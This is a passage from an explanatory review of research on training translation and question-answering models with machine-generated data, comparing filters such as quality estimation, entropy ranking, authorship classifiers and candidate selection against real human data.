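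The effect of errors also depends on whether they are in the text the student reads or the text it learns to write. In back-translation, the errors are in the text it reads, and the text it learns to write is human. A student that sees "Mr President" too often may become more tolerant of strange input. When the student learns to write generated text, as with generated answers, it learns to produce the errors. ToEdit and the truncated loss also used human text, so their results do not show that a developer should prefer unlikely answers from an unreliable generator.

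A practitioner can often get variety by sampling freely, and accuracy by then removing the worst outputs. In the conformal experiments, the generator ran at a high temperature of 1.5, and the filter removed the bad sentences. At a temperature of 0.5, adding generated data barely improved the student model.

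## A direct test of both filters on translation and question answering

Zhang and colleagues tested both a trained quality model and an entropy-based confidence score, after measuring how much a model loses by training on generated text. Their translation data consisted of 1,908,849 pairs of matching German and English sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in several languages. All students translated from German into English, and the generators wrote only the English side, so a student that trained on a mistranslation learned to produce it.

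### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on generated translations

The first student was GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered no other model at the time. Zhang and colleagues picked 5,000 German sentences at random and collected four English translations of each: the human one from Europarl and those by GPT-3.5 itself, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately on each set of translations, adding 1,000 sentences at a time, and measured BLEU on 10,000 other sentences after every step.

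Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the human translations improved it most. GPT-4's translations improved it slightly, GPT-3.5's own translations made no significant difference, and Llama 2's made it clearly worse. This order matches the quality of the training data, measured by BLEU score against the human translations. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's translations scored 0.3454, GPT-3.5's scored 0.3428 and Llama 2's scored 0.2417.

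Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger set of 100,000 sentences, using only human translations and GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's translations still brought no improvement.

Some of the advantage of real data may come from house style. The Parliament's translators produced the human translations in both the training set and the test set, so a student can learn to write "sitting" where most people would write "meeting", which raises its BLEU score. GPT-4 could translate every sentence correctly and still not teach the student these word choices. The preprint scores its students only with BLEU, so the actual loss in translation quality may be smaller than it reports.

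### Translation models trained from scratch

Zhang and colleagues also trained two small transformer translation models from scratch, a weak one on 50,000 human-translated pairs and a strong one on 500,000. Both models then translated 300,000 new German sentences. Each model continued training, in batches of 10,000, on either human translations of these sentences, the weak model's translations or the strong model's.

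The weak model's translations were clearly worse training data than the human ones for both students. The strong model did almost as well when trained on its own translations as on human ones. But the weak student learned more from the strong model's translations than from the human ones for the first 19 batches. To see whether this would last, Zhang and colleagues trained the weak student on another 20 batches. The benefit of the generated translations levelled off after about 30 batches, and human translations were better from then on.

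This is probably ordinary distillation. The strong model had learned from 500,000 human translations and could pass on some of what it had learned. After 19 batches, the student trained on real data had been trained on 240,000 human translations, fewer than half as many as the strong model. A single model's translations are probably also more uniform than those of many translators, which makes them easier to learn from at first. As long as the generated data give better results than the real data, a filter has no lost performance to recover.

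Developers often have some real data and some generated data, so Zhang and colleagues also trained each model on mixtures of human translations and the model's own translations. The weak model did worse the more generated text the mixture contained. Replacing just a quarter of the human translations made it worse, and a mixture with only a quarter human translations was still better than generated text alone. The strong model showed the same tendency less clearly.

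The two models are not quite comparable, because a batch of 10,000 sentences equals 20% of the weak model's original training data but only 2% of the strong model's. The main results stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues instead set each batch to 10% of the model's original data.

### Generated answers to human questions

For question answering they used SQuAD, a set of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages, with answers marked in the passages. BERT, a pretrained language model, converted the text into vectors, and a small network used these to mark the answer. Zhang and colleagues again trained a weak and a strong model:

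| | Articles in training | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 40 | 70.68% | 80.38% |
| Strong model | 200 | 78.47% | 86.54% |

Both models then answered the human-written questions about the remaining articles. Each model continued training on either the human answers, the weak model's answers or the strong model's answers, ten articles at a time, up to 200. The test had 10,570 questions about 48 other articles.

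Generated answers were worse training data than human ones for both students. Unlike in translation, even the strong model's answers did not help the weak student, though they were slightly better than the weak model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss is more severe in question answering than in translation.

One possible reason is that a flawed translation still contains many correct words to learn from, while a wrongly marked answer gives the student the wrong start, the wrong end or both. If the strong model is as accurate on new articles as on the test set, over a fifth of its answers differ from the human ones. Some of these would still be acceptable, since the model's F1 score is well above its exact match score.

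### Errors and vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues compared the four versions of the 5,000 sentences to find out why generated translations are worse training data. Self-BLEU measures how much each sentence overlaps with the others in the same set, so a higher value means more repetitive text.

| Translator | BLEU against human version | Distinct tokens | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 14,604 | 0.1048 |
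| GPT-3.5 | 0.3428 | 13,690 | 0.1154 |
| GPT-4 | 0.3454 | 13,731 | 0.1154 |
| Llama 2 | 0.2417 | 13,081 | 0.1126 |

The GPT models used about 6% fewer distinct tokens than the human translators, and Llama 2 used about 10% fewer. All three models' translations were also more repetitive than the human ones by self-BLEU, with no significant differences among the models.

BLEU also penalises correct translations that use different words, so Zhang and colleagues compared meanings as well. They removed punctuation and common function words, reduced the remaining words to their base forms, turned each translation into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, and measured the similarity between the vectors of the generated and human versions. They concluded that generated translations contain more errors than human ones, and that Llama 2's contain more than the GPT models'.

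These comparisons do not show how much translation errors and a small vocabulary each contribute to the damage from Llama 2's translations. Llama 2 had both the most errors and the smallest vocabulary, and the two GPT models were nearly identical on both measures. The vocabulary counts are also hard to interpret, because a mistranslation can add a new word to the text, and a model that always translates a technical term the same way uses fewer distinct words without being worse.

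### Ranking translations by predicted BLEU

OpenAI's models did not reliably provide token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues used a trained quality model in the fine-tuning experiment. They took another 150,000 sentence pairs from Europarl, had each of the three generators translate the German, and computed BLEU against the human translations. Multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages, turned each German sentence and its generated translation into a single vector. They then trained a simpler statistical model on 80% of the pairs to predict the BLEU score from that vector, and tested it on the other 20%.

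They tried eight kinds of statistical model and built a separate predictor for each generator. Bayesian ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, was slightly better than the others overall. Its predictions were off by 0.160 on average for GPT-3.5, 0.163 for GPT-4 and 0.135 for Llama 2.

An average error of 0.16 is large when the average score is about 0.34. How useful the predictor is for ranking depends on how much the true scores vary. For GPT-3.5, its mean squared error was 0.0415. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the predictor would explain 1 − 0.0415/0.25², or 34%, of their variance, but if the standard deviation were 0.22, it would explain only 14%. The smaller error for Llama 2 may just mean that its scores varied less. Since all eight methods had similar errors, the main limitation was probably the BERT vectors, which may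 not retain the details that separate a good translation from a slightly wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the 5,000 generated translations by predicted BLEU and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them again, starting with the best 1,000. Ranking improved results for all three generators, but they call each improvement small and far from enough to match real data. They added a magnified chart, with an axis marked from 0.335 to 0.350, to make the differences among the GPT runs visible.

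Even this small gain may partly be metric interference, because the data ranking and the student's evaluation were both based on BLEU. Training first on translations in the Parliament's house style, for example, could raise BLEU without making the student more accurate.

Building the filter also required 150,000 human translations, 30 times the number of examples it ranked. A developer with that many translations would do better to fine-tune on them directly, since GPT-3.5 improved considerably with 100,000. The experiment still provides evidence about whether ranking by quality can help, although its predictor is much cruder than quality models trained on human ratings, such as COMETKiwi.

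### Ranking translations and answers by entropy

Zhang and colleagues could use confidence for the models trained from scratch because they had all the probabilities. They computed the mean token entropy of each translation and trained each model on its own translations, starting with those with the lowest entropy.

This helped the weak model somewhat, most clearly after about a third of the translations, or roughly 100,000 sentences. The strong model showed no consistent benefit, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small gap between its own translations and human ones. Its translations probably also varied less in quality, so ranking them would make less difference. Either explanation fits the earlier human ratings, which showed that confidence was least informative when nearly all the translations were good.

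For SQuAD, they computed the entropy over all candidate answers to each question. They then ranked whole articles, rather than individual questions, by the lowest entropy of any answer in the article, and ordered the answers within each article.

This is a very weak filter. SQuAD has about 198 questions per article, so nearly every article contains a few easy ones. If the most confident 1% of answers were spread randomly over the articles, an article would have a chance of $1-0.99^{198}$, or about 86%, of containing at least one of them. An article with one very confident answer and 197 doubtful ones could rank ahead of one whose answers are all fairly reliable.

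Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking articles by average entropy, with much the same results. The average takes every answer into account but hides most of the differences between them. If questions were assigned to articles at random, article averages would vary only about 7% as much as individual answers do ($1/\sqrt{198} \approx 0.07$). Real articles differ in difficulty, so the true figure is probably higher, but selecting whole articles would still keep many bad answers along with the good ones.

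Entropy ranking brought small gains on SQuAD, but they disappeared as the students trained on more articles. The ranking did little to separate good answers from bad, so this result is almost no evidence of how well a confidence filter for individual answers would work.

### Reordering the data instead of filtering it

All these experiments changed the order of the generated examples, but the translation experiments didn't remove any. GPT-3.5 trained on the best 1,000 translations first, then the next 1,000, and so on through all 5,000. The translation models trained from scratch also used the whole pool. On SQuAD, 20 batches used 200 of the 242 remaining articles, so the ranking may have excluded the last 42.

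The results from before the end of each run are a fair test of selection. The original 5,000 sentences were in random order, so the student trained on the best 1,000 translations can be compared with one trained on a random 1,000. Many papers on filtering lack this random-subset control. But by the last step, both students have trained on the same translations, so any remaining difference comes from the order or from chance.

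Gains that fade towards the end of a run therefore don't show that filtering stops working with more data, because by then both students have seen the whole pool. Suppose 90% of the translations in the better half of a pool are correct and 70% in the worse half. Halfway through, 90% of the translations that the student with the ranked data has seen are correct, compared with 80% for the other student. At the end, the figure is 80% for both. The student with the ranked data has also just finished training on the worst part of the pool, which may put it at a disadvantage.

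A developer who filters would leave out the bad examples, so she would want to know whether a student trained on the best third of the pool is better than one trained on all of it, and whether either is better than the model she started with. The comparison with the starting model matters most when the generator is poor. Llama 2's translations made GPT-3.5 worse, so even if ranking them helped a little, the fine-tuned model could still be worse than the original. In that case she should discard the whole pool.

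Easy German sentences probably also ranked higher, because each sentence had only one generated translation. Parliamentary proceedings contain many stock sentences such as "The debate is closed", which are safe to train on but add little to what the student model learns.

The human translations, however, stayed in random order, so part of the remaining gap could come from a difference in the source sentences. Training another student on human translations of the top-ranked German sentences would show how large that part is.

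The preprint presents nearly all of these results as curves, so it gives no precise figure for the share of the loss that filtering recovered. That share was clearly small in the fine-tuning experiments. For the weak translation model, it depends heavily on where in the run it is measured and is highest at around a third of the data.

### Mixing translations from several generators

Ranking by quality can only address errors, so Zhang and colleagues also tried to increase variety by combining translations from different generators. In the fine-tuning experiment, they took either 500 translations per batch from each of two generators, which kept the amount of data the same, or 1,000 from each, which doubled it.

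Training on a mix of GPT-4's and Llama 2's translations gave results between those from either generator alone. A mix of GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's translations matched GPT-4's alone, and was slightly better with twice the data. For the models trained from scratch, mixing the weak and strong models' translations also gave results between the two, and it made the strong student worse as training went on. Doubling the amount of this mixture sped up the decline.

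Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a mixture helps if the generators are about equally good and differ in their wording, but a worse generator adds errors that cancel the benefit.

The evidence for a benefit from variety is weak. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had almost the same BLEU score and vocabulary size, so their mixture should match GPT-4 even if variety made no difference. The slight gain came only with twice as many translations. Zhang and colleagues chose Llama 2 partly because its vocabulary differed more, but any benefit from variety in the Llama 2 mixture was too small to offset the errors.

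A better test mixed the strong model's translations with GPT-3.5's, since both models were competent and had very different training. The weak student trained on this mixture could outperform the one trained on real data. But the strong model's translations alone had already produced that result for 19 batches, and GPT-3.5 had been trained on far more text than either small model. The result may therefore reflect the quality of both sets of translations rather than any benefit from mixing them.

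### Ranking translations by likeness to human text

In their last strategy, Zhang and colleagues used authorship classifiers to find the generated translations that looked most human, and trained the students on those first. They expected this to address both causes of the loss, because a good classifier might recognise errors as well as monotonous wording.

Simple linear methods were the most accurate of the eight tested. The table's last column gives the chance that the classifier scores a random human translation higher than a random generated one, where guessing would give 50%.

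| Generator | Best accuracy | Human translation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 74% |
| Llama 2 | 73% | 81% |
| Weak model | 84% | 92% |
| Strong model | 68% | 75% |

The ranking helped somewhat, but GPT-3.5 still did worse than it did with human translations. When the translations came from a poor generator (Llama 2 in the fine-tuning experiment and the weak model in the others), neither kind of student did as well as it did with real data.

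The weak student trained from scratch again gave the best result. With ranked translations from a better model, it matched or slightly outperformed the student trained on real data for more than 20 batches. Zhang and colleagues call this encouraging, but the better model's translations in random order had already put the student ahead for 19 batches, so most of the improvement came from the better model and not from the ranking.

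They also conclude that a more accurate classifier generally leads to better results. That may be true of the improvement over unranked data, but the classifier was most accurate on the weak model's translations, which were the worst training data in absolute terms in the from-scratch experiments. Bad translations are easy to recognise as machine-generated, and ranking them does not improve them. Filtering by likeness to human text is most useful when a pool contains some translations as good as human ones and the classifier can find them. The classifier's overall accuracy is only a rough guide to whether it can.

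Such a classifier has an easier task when the pool also contains real human text. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) studied training data that mixes human and generated passages without labels. They trained a detector, adjusted it to make its probabilities better match its accuracy, and used these probabilities to decide which passages to sample for training. This prevented collapse in two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and improved performance when the pool contained enough human text.

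Drayson and colleagues' pool included human-written text, so their detector could improve the training data by finding it, whereas Zhang and colleagues ranked only generated translations. The detector also had much more text to judge, since the generated part of each passage was 256 tokens long and a translation was usually a single sentence. Drayson and colleagues' success therefore supports using a detector to recover human text from a mixed pool, but is only weak evidence that generated text is better training data when it looks human.

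### The journal version

*Management Science* published a revised version of the paper online in May 2026. In it, Zhang and colleagues again find that training on generated text handicaps fine-tuned models, and that all three strategies help but don't fully close the gap. The abstract no longer mentions the exceptions in which a weak student did better with generated text than with real data.

Zhang and colleagues no longer cite SQuAD, BERT or the work by Fomicheva and colleagues from which they took the entropy score, so they appear to have removed the SQuAD and entropy experiments from the main article. They now cite COMET and BLEURT, which depend less on exact wording than BLEU does. If real data still scores higher on these metrics, house style becomes a less likely explanation for the gap.

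The abstract describes fine-tuning several unnamed language models, while the preprint describes fine-tuning only GPT-3.5. The model reports in the reference list, such as those for GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 3, were already in the preprint, so they don't show which other models were fine-tuned. These models are now several generations old. A current model would make fewer translation mistakes, so errors should cause less of the loss and a filter would have less to remove, but the model would still not automatically write like the Parliament's translators.

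The most interesting addition is an experiment on generating creative ideas, a task with no correct answer to compare against. People judged ideas that language models had produced, and Zhang and colleagues used these preferences for fine-tuning. Human judges found that the models' ideas improved. Zhang and colleagues probably used direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that they now cite.

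This differs from their filters in two ways that could explain the better result. The model also learns from the rejected ideas, which a filter would discard. And the judgments come from people who looked at the ideas, so they add information the generator did not have. An entropy score adds no such information, and the BLEU predictor could add only a rough approximation of what it had learned from 150,000 human translations.

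## Filtering generated translations

Zhang and colleagues gained little from filtering, but they ranked only one translation per sentence, using a crude predictor or the generator's entropy. Other researchers have generated hundreds of translations of each sentence and kept the one that an accurate quality model scored highest. The improvement such a filter can bring depends partly on whether the generator produced the source sentence or the target sentence.

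### Forward translation and back-translation

Suppose a developer wants to train a model, the student, to translate Estonian into English but has few human translations. If she has plenty of Estonian text, she can use forward translation, in which a generator translates that text into English and the student trains on the resulting pairs, with human text as input and generated text as output. If she has plenty of English text, she can use back-translation, in which a generator translates it into Estonian and the student trains with the generated Estonian as input and the human English as output.

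Errors usually do more harm in forward translation because they end up in the text the student learns to write. If the generator translates the Estonian word for "closed" as "open", the student learns to write "open". In back-translation, a similar mistake puts a wrong word in the Estonian input, but the English sentence the student learns to write is still correct.

In *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) measured the difference by generating each kind of data twice, once with a weaker model and once with a stronger one. The student scores below are averages over two Estonian–English test sets.

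| Generated data added | Generator's BLEU | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.6 |
| Back-translation, weaker generator | 12 | 20.3 |
| Back-translation, stronger generator | 18 | 25.0 |
| Forward translation, weaker generator | 15 | 17.5 |
| Forward translation, stronger generator | 17 | 20.7 |

Even poor back-translations helped the student slightly, while poor forward translations made it worse than using no generated data. Each extra BLEU point in the generator raised the student's score by about 1.6 points in forward translation and 0.8 in back-translation. For Finnish–English, the figures were about 0.3 and 0.1. Filtering out errors can therefore help more in forward translation. Edunov and colleagues found that noisier text can even be better in back-translation.

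BLEU alone would have been a misleading basis for choosing between forward translation and back-translation for French–English. On text originally written in French, BLEU scores were mostly higher for the student trained on forward translations. But four native English speakers rated that student's fluency at 3.60 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the back-translation student and 3.87 for the model trained without generated data. Their ratings of how well the three models preserved meaning did not differ significantly.

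Back-translation needs good text in the target language, which can be hard to find for a language like Hausa. In *TopXGen*, Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter language model write paragraphs on Wikipedia topics in ten languages. NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, then translated the sentences into English. The method relies on language models being better at writing in these languages than at translating into them. The only filters removed near-duplicates, sentences in the wrong language and overlap with the test data. Zebaze and colleagues report results comparable to those from training on human-translated datasets.

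Forward translation can also work for such languages, even when the translations contain many errors. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate English parliamentary text into seven languages and removed only the sentences that a language identifier rejected, about 0.45% of the total. Native speakers scored over 92% of the Macedonian and Ukrainian translations at least 80 out of 100, but scored about 40% of the Georgian ones below 40.

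The Georgian data was nevertheless the most useful of the three for OPUS-MT, a family of small translation models. Fine-tuning on it raised chrF from 42.7 to 50.2, whereas the Macedonian and Ukrainian data lowered chrF by 2.5 and 3.2 points. The Georgian model had been much weaker, so it had more room to improve. The other two were already good, and training on parliamentary text may have made them less suited to the web articles in the test. The same data improved NLLB in all three languages, so a developer can't judge from the data's quality score whether it will help her student model.

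### The best of 256 candidates

*MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues at Google, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of what a filter recovers in translation. The experiment used an English–German model of 375 million parameters as both generator and student, and 30,426 English sentences that already had human translations. The model first produced one translation of each sentence by beam search. It then produced 256 candidates per sentence by random sampling, with very unlikely words excluded, and a filter kept one candidate for each sentence.

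One filter was a QE model, a version of MetricX, which scored each candidate $y$ against the source $x$. The other chose the candidate that agreed best with the rest, a method called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding:

$$y_{\text{QE}} = \arg\max_{y \in H} u(y, x), \qquad y_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in H} \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y' \in H} u(y, y')$$

Here $H$ is the set of candidates and $u$ is a metric. The MBR filter used BLEURT, which normally compares a translation with a human reference, but it used each candidate as a reference for the others. If most candidates translate a sentence as "the meeting is closed" and one translates it as "the shop is closed", the filter favors the meeting translation. It also favors a mistaken translation if most candidates share the mistake.

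Agreement also takes far more compute. With 256 candidates, it requires comparing about 65,000 ordered pairs per sentence, which took 7.65 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. The QE model took 4.2 seconds on an older chip.

Finkelstein and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of translations. They evaluated these copies mainly with Comet20, the 2020 version of COMET, because neither filter had used it. Higher scores are better in every column.

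| Fine-tuned on | Comet20 | chrF | MetricX-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 57.79 | 82.54 | 80.52 |
| Beam-search translations | 57.08 | 82.76 | 79.99 |
| Candidates chosen by agreement | 58.02 | 83.46 | 80.36 |
| Candidates chosen by QE | 59.63 | 83.33 | 81.25 |
| Human translations | 60.95 | 83.51 | 81.53 |

Training on its own beam-search output made the model slightly worse on Comet20, and training on human translations made it much better. If the beam-search translations count as the unfiltered data, the share of the loss recovered by QE selection is

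$$\frac{59.63 - 57.08}{60.95 - 57.08} = \frac{2.55}{3.87} \approx 66\%$$

The comparison is fairly well controlled because all the fine-tuned students had the same English sentences and one translation of each, so filtering could not improve the results by keeping easy sentences or shrinking the dataset. On the paper's six automatic metrics, the share ranges from 66% to 82%. The highest figure is for MetricX-XXL, which is closely related to the QE model that selected the data.

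The comparison still lacks a student trained on one random candidate per sentence, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the QE model and how much from replacing beam search with sampling. A developer may also care more about improvement over the model she already has. QE selection added 1.84 points over the base model, 58% of the 3.16 points that human translations added.

Selection by agreement recovered only 24% on Comet20 but 93% on chrF. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that a weak generator's candidates are poor substitutes for human references, which would explain the Comet20 result but not the chrF one.

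The recovered share was even higher in two other language directions. For German–English, the QE-trained student scored 55.10, compared with 54.15 for human translations and 51.77 for beam search, a recovered share of 140%. For English–Japanese, the share was 111%, though with only 1,000 sentences. The English–Japanese beam-search score is the base model's score, because no later version of the beam-search student did better on the development set. Shares above 100% mean that the selected translations were better training data than these human ones, at least by Comet20.

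In further tests on English–German, the student trained on 30,000 translations selected by the filter scored about the same as one trained on 5,000 human translations. Choosing among 32 candidates worked as well as choosing among 256. But when the improved student generated and selected a second set of translations for further training, its score fell from 59.63 to 58.06.

They also tried back-translation, using QE to choose among English versions of German sentences. The student trained on this data scored 59.12, slightly below the one trained on selected forward translations. There was no unfiltered back-translation to compare it with, so the result doesn't show how much selection helped.

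### Human ratings and a stronger teacher

Finkelstein and colleagues then used 200,000 English sentences from the web, which had no human translations. The student's own model translated them in one set of experiments, and PaLM-2 Bison, a much larger Google language model, translated them in another. Nine professional translators marked the errors in some of the students' translations, and a lower error score is better.

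| Training | Trained on the 30,426 human translations? | Comet20 | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 57.79 | 1.422 |
| Human translations | Yes | 60.95 | 1.183 |
| Human, then own beam-search output | Yes | 60.06 | – |
| Human, then own output chosen by QE | Yes | 61.11 | 1.099 |
| PaLM-2 output chosen by QE | No | 62.34 | – |
| PaLM-2 output chosen by agreement | No | 63.51 | – |
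| Human, then unfiltered PaLM-2 output | Yes | 61.61 | – |
| Human, then PaLM-2 output chosen by QE | Yes | 62.35 | 1.085 |
| Human, then PaLM-2 output chosen by agreement | Yes | 63.62 | – |

The human ratings support filtering, but they do not test the 66% figure. The translators did not rate the student that scored 59.63, and both filtered students they did rate had already trained on the human translations. Further training on the model's own selected output lowered the error score by another 7%, although Comet20 hardly changed.

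Finkelstein and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-2 on human translations before using it as the teacher. Two students trained on PaLM-2's translations, but not on the human ones, outperformed the student trained on the human translations. They also had more than six times as many training sentences. The result is encouraging for developers with a strong teacher and a lot of untranslated text, but it doesn't show that a selected translation is more useful for training than a human one.

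Part of the gain also came from the teacher rather than the filter. For students already trained on human translations, unfiltered PaLM-2 output raised the score by 0.66 points. QE selection added another 0.74, and selection by agreement added 2.01. Comet20 may overrate the agreement method because it was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT, but a newer version of MetricX also ranked that student first.

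PaLM-2 translations selected by quality estimation (QE) were better training data than its unfiltered translations, even though they scored lower on Comet20. On the test set, the QE-selected translations scored 60.86, while those from greedy decoding scored 63.23.

### Training from scratch

Selected translations are not always better training data. In a follow-up, *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*, Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024) used PaLM-2 to generate 512 candidates for each of about a million English sentences and 900,000 longer passages. They selected sentence translations by agreement and passage translations by QE, then compared the selected translations with greedy output, in which the model always writes the most likely next word. The students had 602 million parameters and were scored on English–German translation with COMET22, a later version of COMET.

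| Generated data | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned after training on web data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 81.67 | 81.49 |
| Selected output | 79.68 | 82.52 |

Training on selected translations hurt student models trained from scratch but helped those that could already translate. After reading examples, Finkelstein and colleagues suggested that the selected translations were freer and therefore harder for an untrained model to learn from. The effect of training order fits this explanation. A student trained first on greedy output and then on selected output scored 82.78, compared with 81.48 for the reverse order.

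This follow-up compares synthetic data with real data of equal size, but the real data was poor. Finkelstein and colleagues took 296 million sentence pairs, mostly from the web, and used a QE model to pick about a million. A student trained on those scored 43.18, while one trained on the same number of selected PaLM-2 sentences scored 72.05. A student trained on all 296 million pairs scored 78.79, so the filter had picked an unusually bad 0.3%. A random sample of a million pairs would have been a useful control. For German–English, the full web data scored 82.41 on COMET22, slightly above the selected translations (82.02) but below the greedy ones (83.30).

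### Nineteen African languages

In the largest recent test of filtering, TranslatePsy-AfriSLM (August 2026), Gritta and colleagues built small translation models for 19 African languages. They generated the translations with NLLB-3.3B, and their final filter combined three quality models: MetricX and two for African languages, SSA-COMET and AfriCOMET.

The three models use different scales, and on MetricX lower is better. Gritta and colleagues therefore compared every score with the scores of human translations in the same direction, taken from a collection of about 352,000 pairs. For quality model $m$ and translation direction $d$,

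$$z_m = \pm\, 0.6745 \cdot \frac{x - \text{median}_{d,m}}{\text{MAD}_{d,m}}$$

where $x$ is the generated translation's score. MAD is the median absolute deviation, meaning the typical distance of a human translation's score from the median. The sign is negative for MetricX. The combined score is the average of the three $z$ values.

In an invented example, human translations into Zulu have a median MetricX score of 4 and a MAD of 1. A generated translation with a score of 2.5 gets $z = -0.6745 \times (2.5-4)/1 \approx 1.01$. If the other two models give it 0.27 and 0.54, its combined score is about 0.61.

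That translation would narrowly miss the final dataset's average threshold of 0.68. A value of 0.6745 on a single metric means one MAD above the human median, and if scores are symmetric around the median, only a quarter of human translations score that high. The filter thus kept generated translations that the quality models rated about as highly as the best quarter of human ones. Gritta and colleagues doubt that the translations are that good, since the trained student models still perform worse than models do in European and Asian languages.

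They tested the combined score against random selection, as they had the individual quality models. For translation out of English, the filter improved MetricX by 9.57%, SSA-COMET by 4.32% and chrF++ by 0.73%. Of these metrics, only chrF++ was not used to select the data, and it rose by 0.3 points on a scale of 100. For translation into English, chrF++ fell by about one point on both test sets reported, although COMET22, also not used in the selection, rose slightly. The filter probably improved the data, but much less than the MetricX figure suggests.

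The direction of scoring also matters because it determines which text the quality model evaluates. A model scoring an English-Zulu pair evaluates the Zulu only if the developer enters the English as the source. Developers can easily get this wrong in back-translation, where the generator translates in one direction and the student in the other. Filtering with the direction reversed made MetricX scores 12.0% worse and SSA-COMET scores 3.1% worse than filtering in the student's direction. But chrF++ rose by 0.1%, so metric interference may again explain part of the apparent decline. Scoring in the student's direction is still the sensible default because it checks the text that the student learns to write.

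The final 2-billion-parameter student beat its NLLB-3.3B teacher on all five metrics and all three test sets. For example, its chrF++ was 50.0 against 48.9 on Flores-200, a common test set of web articles. Two language models used as judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also preferred it, but no people rated the translations. Besides the filter, the student had the advantages of starting from Qwen3.5, a multilingual language model, and of training on millions of instruction-following examples, about half of them in African languages. It's unclear how much the filter contributed, because there is no comparison with a student trained on the same full mixture but with unfiltered translations.

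The paper's best-known result, a 96% cut in training tokens without loss of quality, comes from translations collected from public repositories, not from the generated ones. The collected translations are mostly noisy web text, though some are machine-made. A student trained on all 44.93 billion tokens of that collection scored 0.528 on SSA-COMET, and one trained on the best 1.76 billion scored 0.530. The generated translations were much cleaner to begin with. The best student trained on them used the largest filtered set, 32.37 billion tokens kept at the loosest of three thresholds, and scored 0.632.

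### Whole documents

Sentence pairs can't teach a model to keep names and pronouns consistent across a page, and human translations of whole documents are scarce. *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation* (Kim, Sker and Kim, March 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to translate 20,000 English news articles into German. The main concern was that the model would invent or omit content.

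The articles were filtered in three ways. BLEU and COMET compared each translation with Google Translate's version of the same article, and LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in different languages into comparable vectors, compared the meaning of the source and the translation. Each student was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained first on 20,000 human-translated sentences and then on 2,000 generated documents.

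| Filter | Documents that passed | Student's BLEU | Student's COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.07 | 0.697 |
| LaBSE, loosest threshold | 99.6% | 14.04 | 0.691 |
| COMET, loosest threshold | 99.6% | 15.66 | 0.697 |
| All three, stricter thresholds | 74.0% | 15.96 | 0.701 |

The full filter's gain of 0.89 BLEU may be due to chance, though Kim and colleagues conclude that combining the filters significantly improves quality. The filters in the two middle rows each removed fewer than 100 of the 20,000 documents, so a sample of 2,000 from what remained was almost the same as a random sample. Yet the two students differed by 1.62 BLEU, much more than the full filter's gain. Repeated runs with different samples would be needed to tell that gain from chance.

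The filters also favor translations that resemble the output of Google Translate, which Kim and colleagues chose as a conventional sentence-by-sentence system. The filters may therefore remove documents in which Llama used the wider context well, even though using that context was the reason for generating whole documents.

### TranslateGemma

Generating 128 candidates for every sentence wastes compute if most sentences are easy. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), which presents open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, describes a method that uses less. For each language pair, Google's translation team started with a million texts of varied length. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated each text twice, once greedily and once by random sampling, and a QE version of MetricX scored both translations.

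The team kept the texts for which the sampled translation beat the greedy one by the widest margin, up to about 10,000 per language pair. They generated 128 candidate translations for each of these texts only and used MetricX to choose the best. Gemini then checked the results for formatting problems and obvious errors. Selecting the texts takes 2 million translations and generating the candidates takes about 1.3 million, compared with 128 million for generating 128 candidates for every text.

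This method also avoids the usual preference for easy inputs. If a short sentence has one obvious translation, both attempts are the same, so the gain is zero and the method discards the sentence. However, some of the largest gains may come from MetricX scoring one of the two translations incorrectly, so the method could select for the metric's errors as well as for difficult text.

The finished models were clearly better than the Gemma 3 models they started from. Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter versions in ten language directions and found fewer or less serious errors in seven. Japanese–English got worse, as mistranslated names raised the error score from 11.6 to 13.4. The two directions into German scored about the same as before, although MetricX had shown a large improvement for English–German, from 1.63 to 1.19, on a different test set.

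These results don't isolate the effect of the filter, because the report has no student trained on unfiltered Gemini translations. The models also trained on human translations for less common languages and then went through reinforcement learning, with MetricX as one of the rewards.

### Comparisons with equal amounts of real data

Computing the share of the loss recovered requires both an unfiltered student and a student trained on an equal amount of real data. Only two of the six experiments in the table include both.

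| Experiment | Equal amount of unfiltered generated data | Equal amount of real data |
|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein and colleagues (2023), model's own translations | Yes, from beam search | Yes |
| The same paper, PaLM-2 as teacher | Only for students already trained on human translations | No |
| Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), training from scratch | Yes, greedy output | Yes, but badly filtered web data |
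| Gritta and colleagues | Yes, random choice | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No |
| *TranslateGemma Technical Report* | No | No |

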